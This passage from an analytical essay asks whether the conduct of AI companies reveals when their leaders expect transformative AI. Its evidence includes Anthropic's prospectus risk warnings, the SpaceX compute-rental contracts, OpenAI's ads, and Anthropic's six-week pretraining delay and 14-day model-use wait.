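Anthropic's warnings to investors are more direct evidence of what it expects. Its October prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On November 2, Anthropic added that future models might "imminently" meet the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). No current model had met it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company based this warning on internal estimates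 and its expectations for the next generation of models. Anthropic also admitted that it had been slow to notice some past accelerations in its research.

Skeptics think such warnings are partly marketing. The warnings also protect Anthropic from lawsuits, which is why companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that Anthropic played down the danger in its October filing to sound like a normal company. A warning that something "may" happen is easy to make, but this one is unusually specific, and few companies would have added it during a share sale unless they expected AI to speed up research soon. It is evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect this, which could happen years before AGI.

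### Why SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. His rocket company, SpaceX, has since absorbed his AI company, xAI, and become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

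Either company can leave the two agreements long before 2029 by giving 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027. If either company gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion from December on, less than a sixth of the headline figure.

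Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term because "we might need it back at some point" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Someone who expected superhuman AI soon would want the right to take the computing capacity back. But the short term also helped SpaceX argue to regulators that its business didn't depend on Anthropic, and that it therefore didn't have to file the contracts publicly.

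SpaceX also kept some computing for itself. It was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in May while renting out part of its capacity, according to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculate that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in rent in the third quarter, more than a third of its revenue. Parekh credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

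At the full rate, SpaceX will collect about $37 billion a year, nearly enough to build a gigawatt of computing capacity at Epoch AI's cost estimate. Musk could be giving up computing now to have more later. That is a good trade if he expects superhuman AI in 2030, but a poor one if he expects it in early 2027, because most of the new computers would arrive too late.

The October changes make the mismatch worse. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have had its computers back by early November 2026. Musk gave up that right until the spring of 2027, a period in which he had said superhuman AI might arrive. Suppose a year of renting to Anthropic lowered SpaceX's chance of building such AI first by five percentage points. The rent would make up for this only if being first was worth less than about $740 billion, and a value that low is hard to reconcile with Musk's description of what superhuman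 AI could do.

Musk could rent these computers to Anthropic and still expect superhuman AI by 2027 if he thinks they would barely improve xAI's chances, or that several companies will share the rewards. The contract is evidence that he doubts either that superhuman AI will arrive very early, that the race will have only one winner, or that SpaceX has a serious chance of winning it, but it doesn't show which.

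### What would count against a stated belief

Defenders of the companies can explain all of this conduct. Revenue pays for research, a listing raises money quickly, and a careful company prepares for the possibility that it is wrong, as Amodei does when he limits his orders for computing. But if these explanations could fit anything a company did, its conduct, including its spending on computing, would not be evidence of when its leaders expect transformative AI.

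Some conduct would be much harder to reconcile with short timelines. A leader who expects AGI in 2028 should be reluctant to give up anything that would help reach it in exchange for a later payoff. If OpenAI moved large amounts of research computing to its ad business in 2027 for revenue it expected in 2030, that would suggest it doubted its goal for 2028. A new SpaceX contract that couldn't be canceled until 2029 would raise the same doubt about Musk's date, unless he had changed it. Anthropic could undermine its stated belief by leaving its new cash in bonds while suppliers offered it computing for 2027 on good terms. Twenty-year power contracts are consistent with short timelines, because buying power for 2045 takes little away from research in 2027.

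The amount a company spends preparing to be wrong should also match its leader's doubts. Amodei is much more confident that a "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years than within the next few. So he has good reason to hedge heavily against a two-year delay, and much less reason to spend on a business that would be profitable only if AGI took until 2040.

So far, the SpaceX contract comes closest to being at odds with short timelines. OpenAI's introduction of ads is weak evidence that Altman doesn't expect AGI soon. If 80% of leaders in his position would introduce ads if they expected AGI soon, and 95% would if they didn't, then an observer who put the chance that Altman expects AGI soon at 50% should lower it to 46% after seeing the ads.

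### Doubters who spend heavily

A company's conduct doesn't always reveal its leader's timeline. Satya Nadella expects the economic transition to take decades, but Microsoft puts about half of its revenue into capital investment. Sundar Pichai didn't expect AGI by 2030, but Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments. Some critics treat ads as proof that a company doesn't believe in short timelines, but by the same reasoning, spending on data centers would prove that both men secretly expect AGI soon.

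OpenAI's ads are much more likely to reflect the need to serve customers and keep up with rivals than doubt about short timelines. Critics who accept that explanation for Microsoft's data centers can hardly reject it for OpenAI's ads. These business pressures make both data centers and ads weak evidence of when a company expects transformative AI.

### Slowing down as a signal

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier"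 before using it for research on more capable models, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Restraint is a different kind of evidence from spending. A leader might expect AGI in 2028 and see no reason to slow down, or fear AI greatly but not expect the danger until 2045. Delaying a model for safety in 2026 makes most sense for someone who thinks dangerous AI is possible and near. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause but argues that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

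How much the delay reveals depends on how far it sets Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can use better methods, and the company has plenty of other uses for its chips. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

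The commercial cost is probably larger than the effect on capabilities. If better models produced half of Anthropic's $5.2 billion revenue increase in the third quarter, and the next model would bring a similar gain, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, or around 7% of a quarter's revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time.

Anthropic could have accepted that cost for reasons besides fear of AGI. A stolen model would hurt its business even if AGI were decades away, and voters and lawmakers were turning against AI companies. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices, so restraint can help it hire. Lotz reports that the company has also paused some model launches. This gives up sales more directly, but Anthropic can still use an unreleased model in its own research. In *On Dario’s Second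 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the company sometimes, but not always, accepts near-term costs to do the right thing.

The delay is still somewhat surprising. In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, which is modest evidence that Amodei thinks the danger is near.

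The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But how much a company gives up by waiting depends on how useful each new model is for research. A leader who thought new models would barely speed up research could promise to wait 14 days and lose almost nothing, while one who expected a large speedup would be making a real sacrifice. Adopting the rule in 2026 therefore reveals little compared with keeping it when a new model could double the pace of research.

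Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. If he thought new models added little to research, Anthropic could adopt the longer wait alone and lose almost nothing. The company may only want to start with a small experiment, but its shorter wait is also consistent with Amodei expecting those models to matter a great deal and not wanting to fall behind rivals who use theirs at once.
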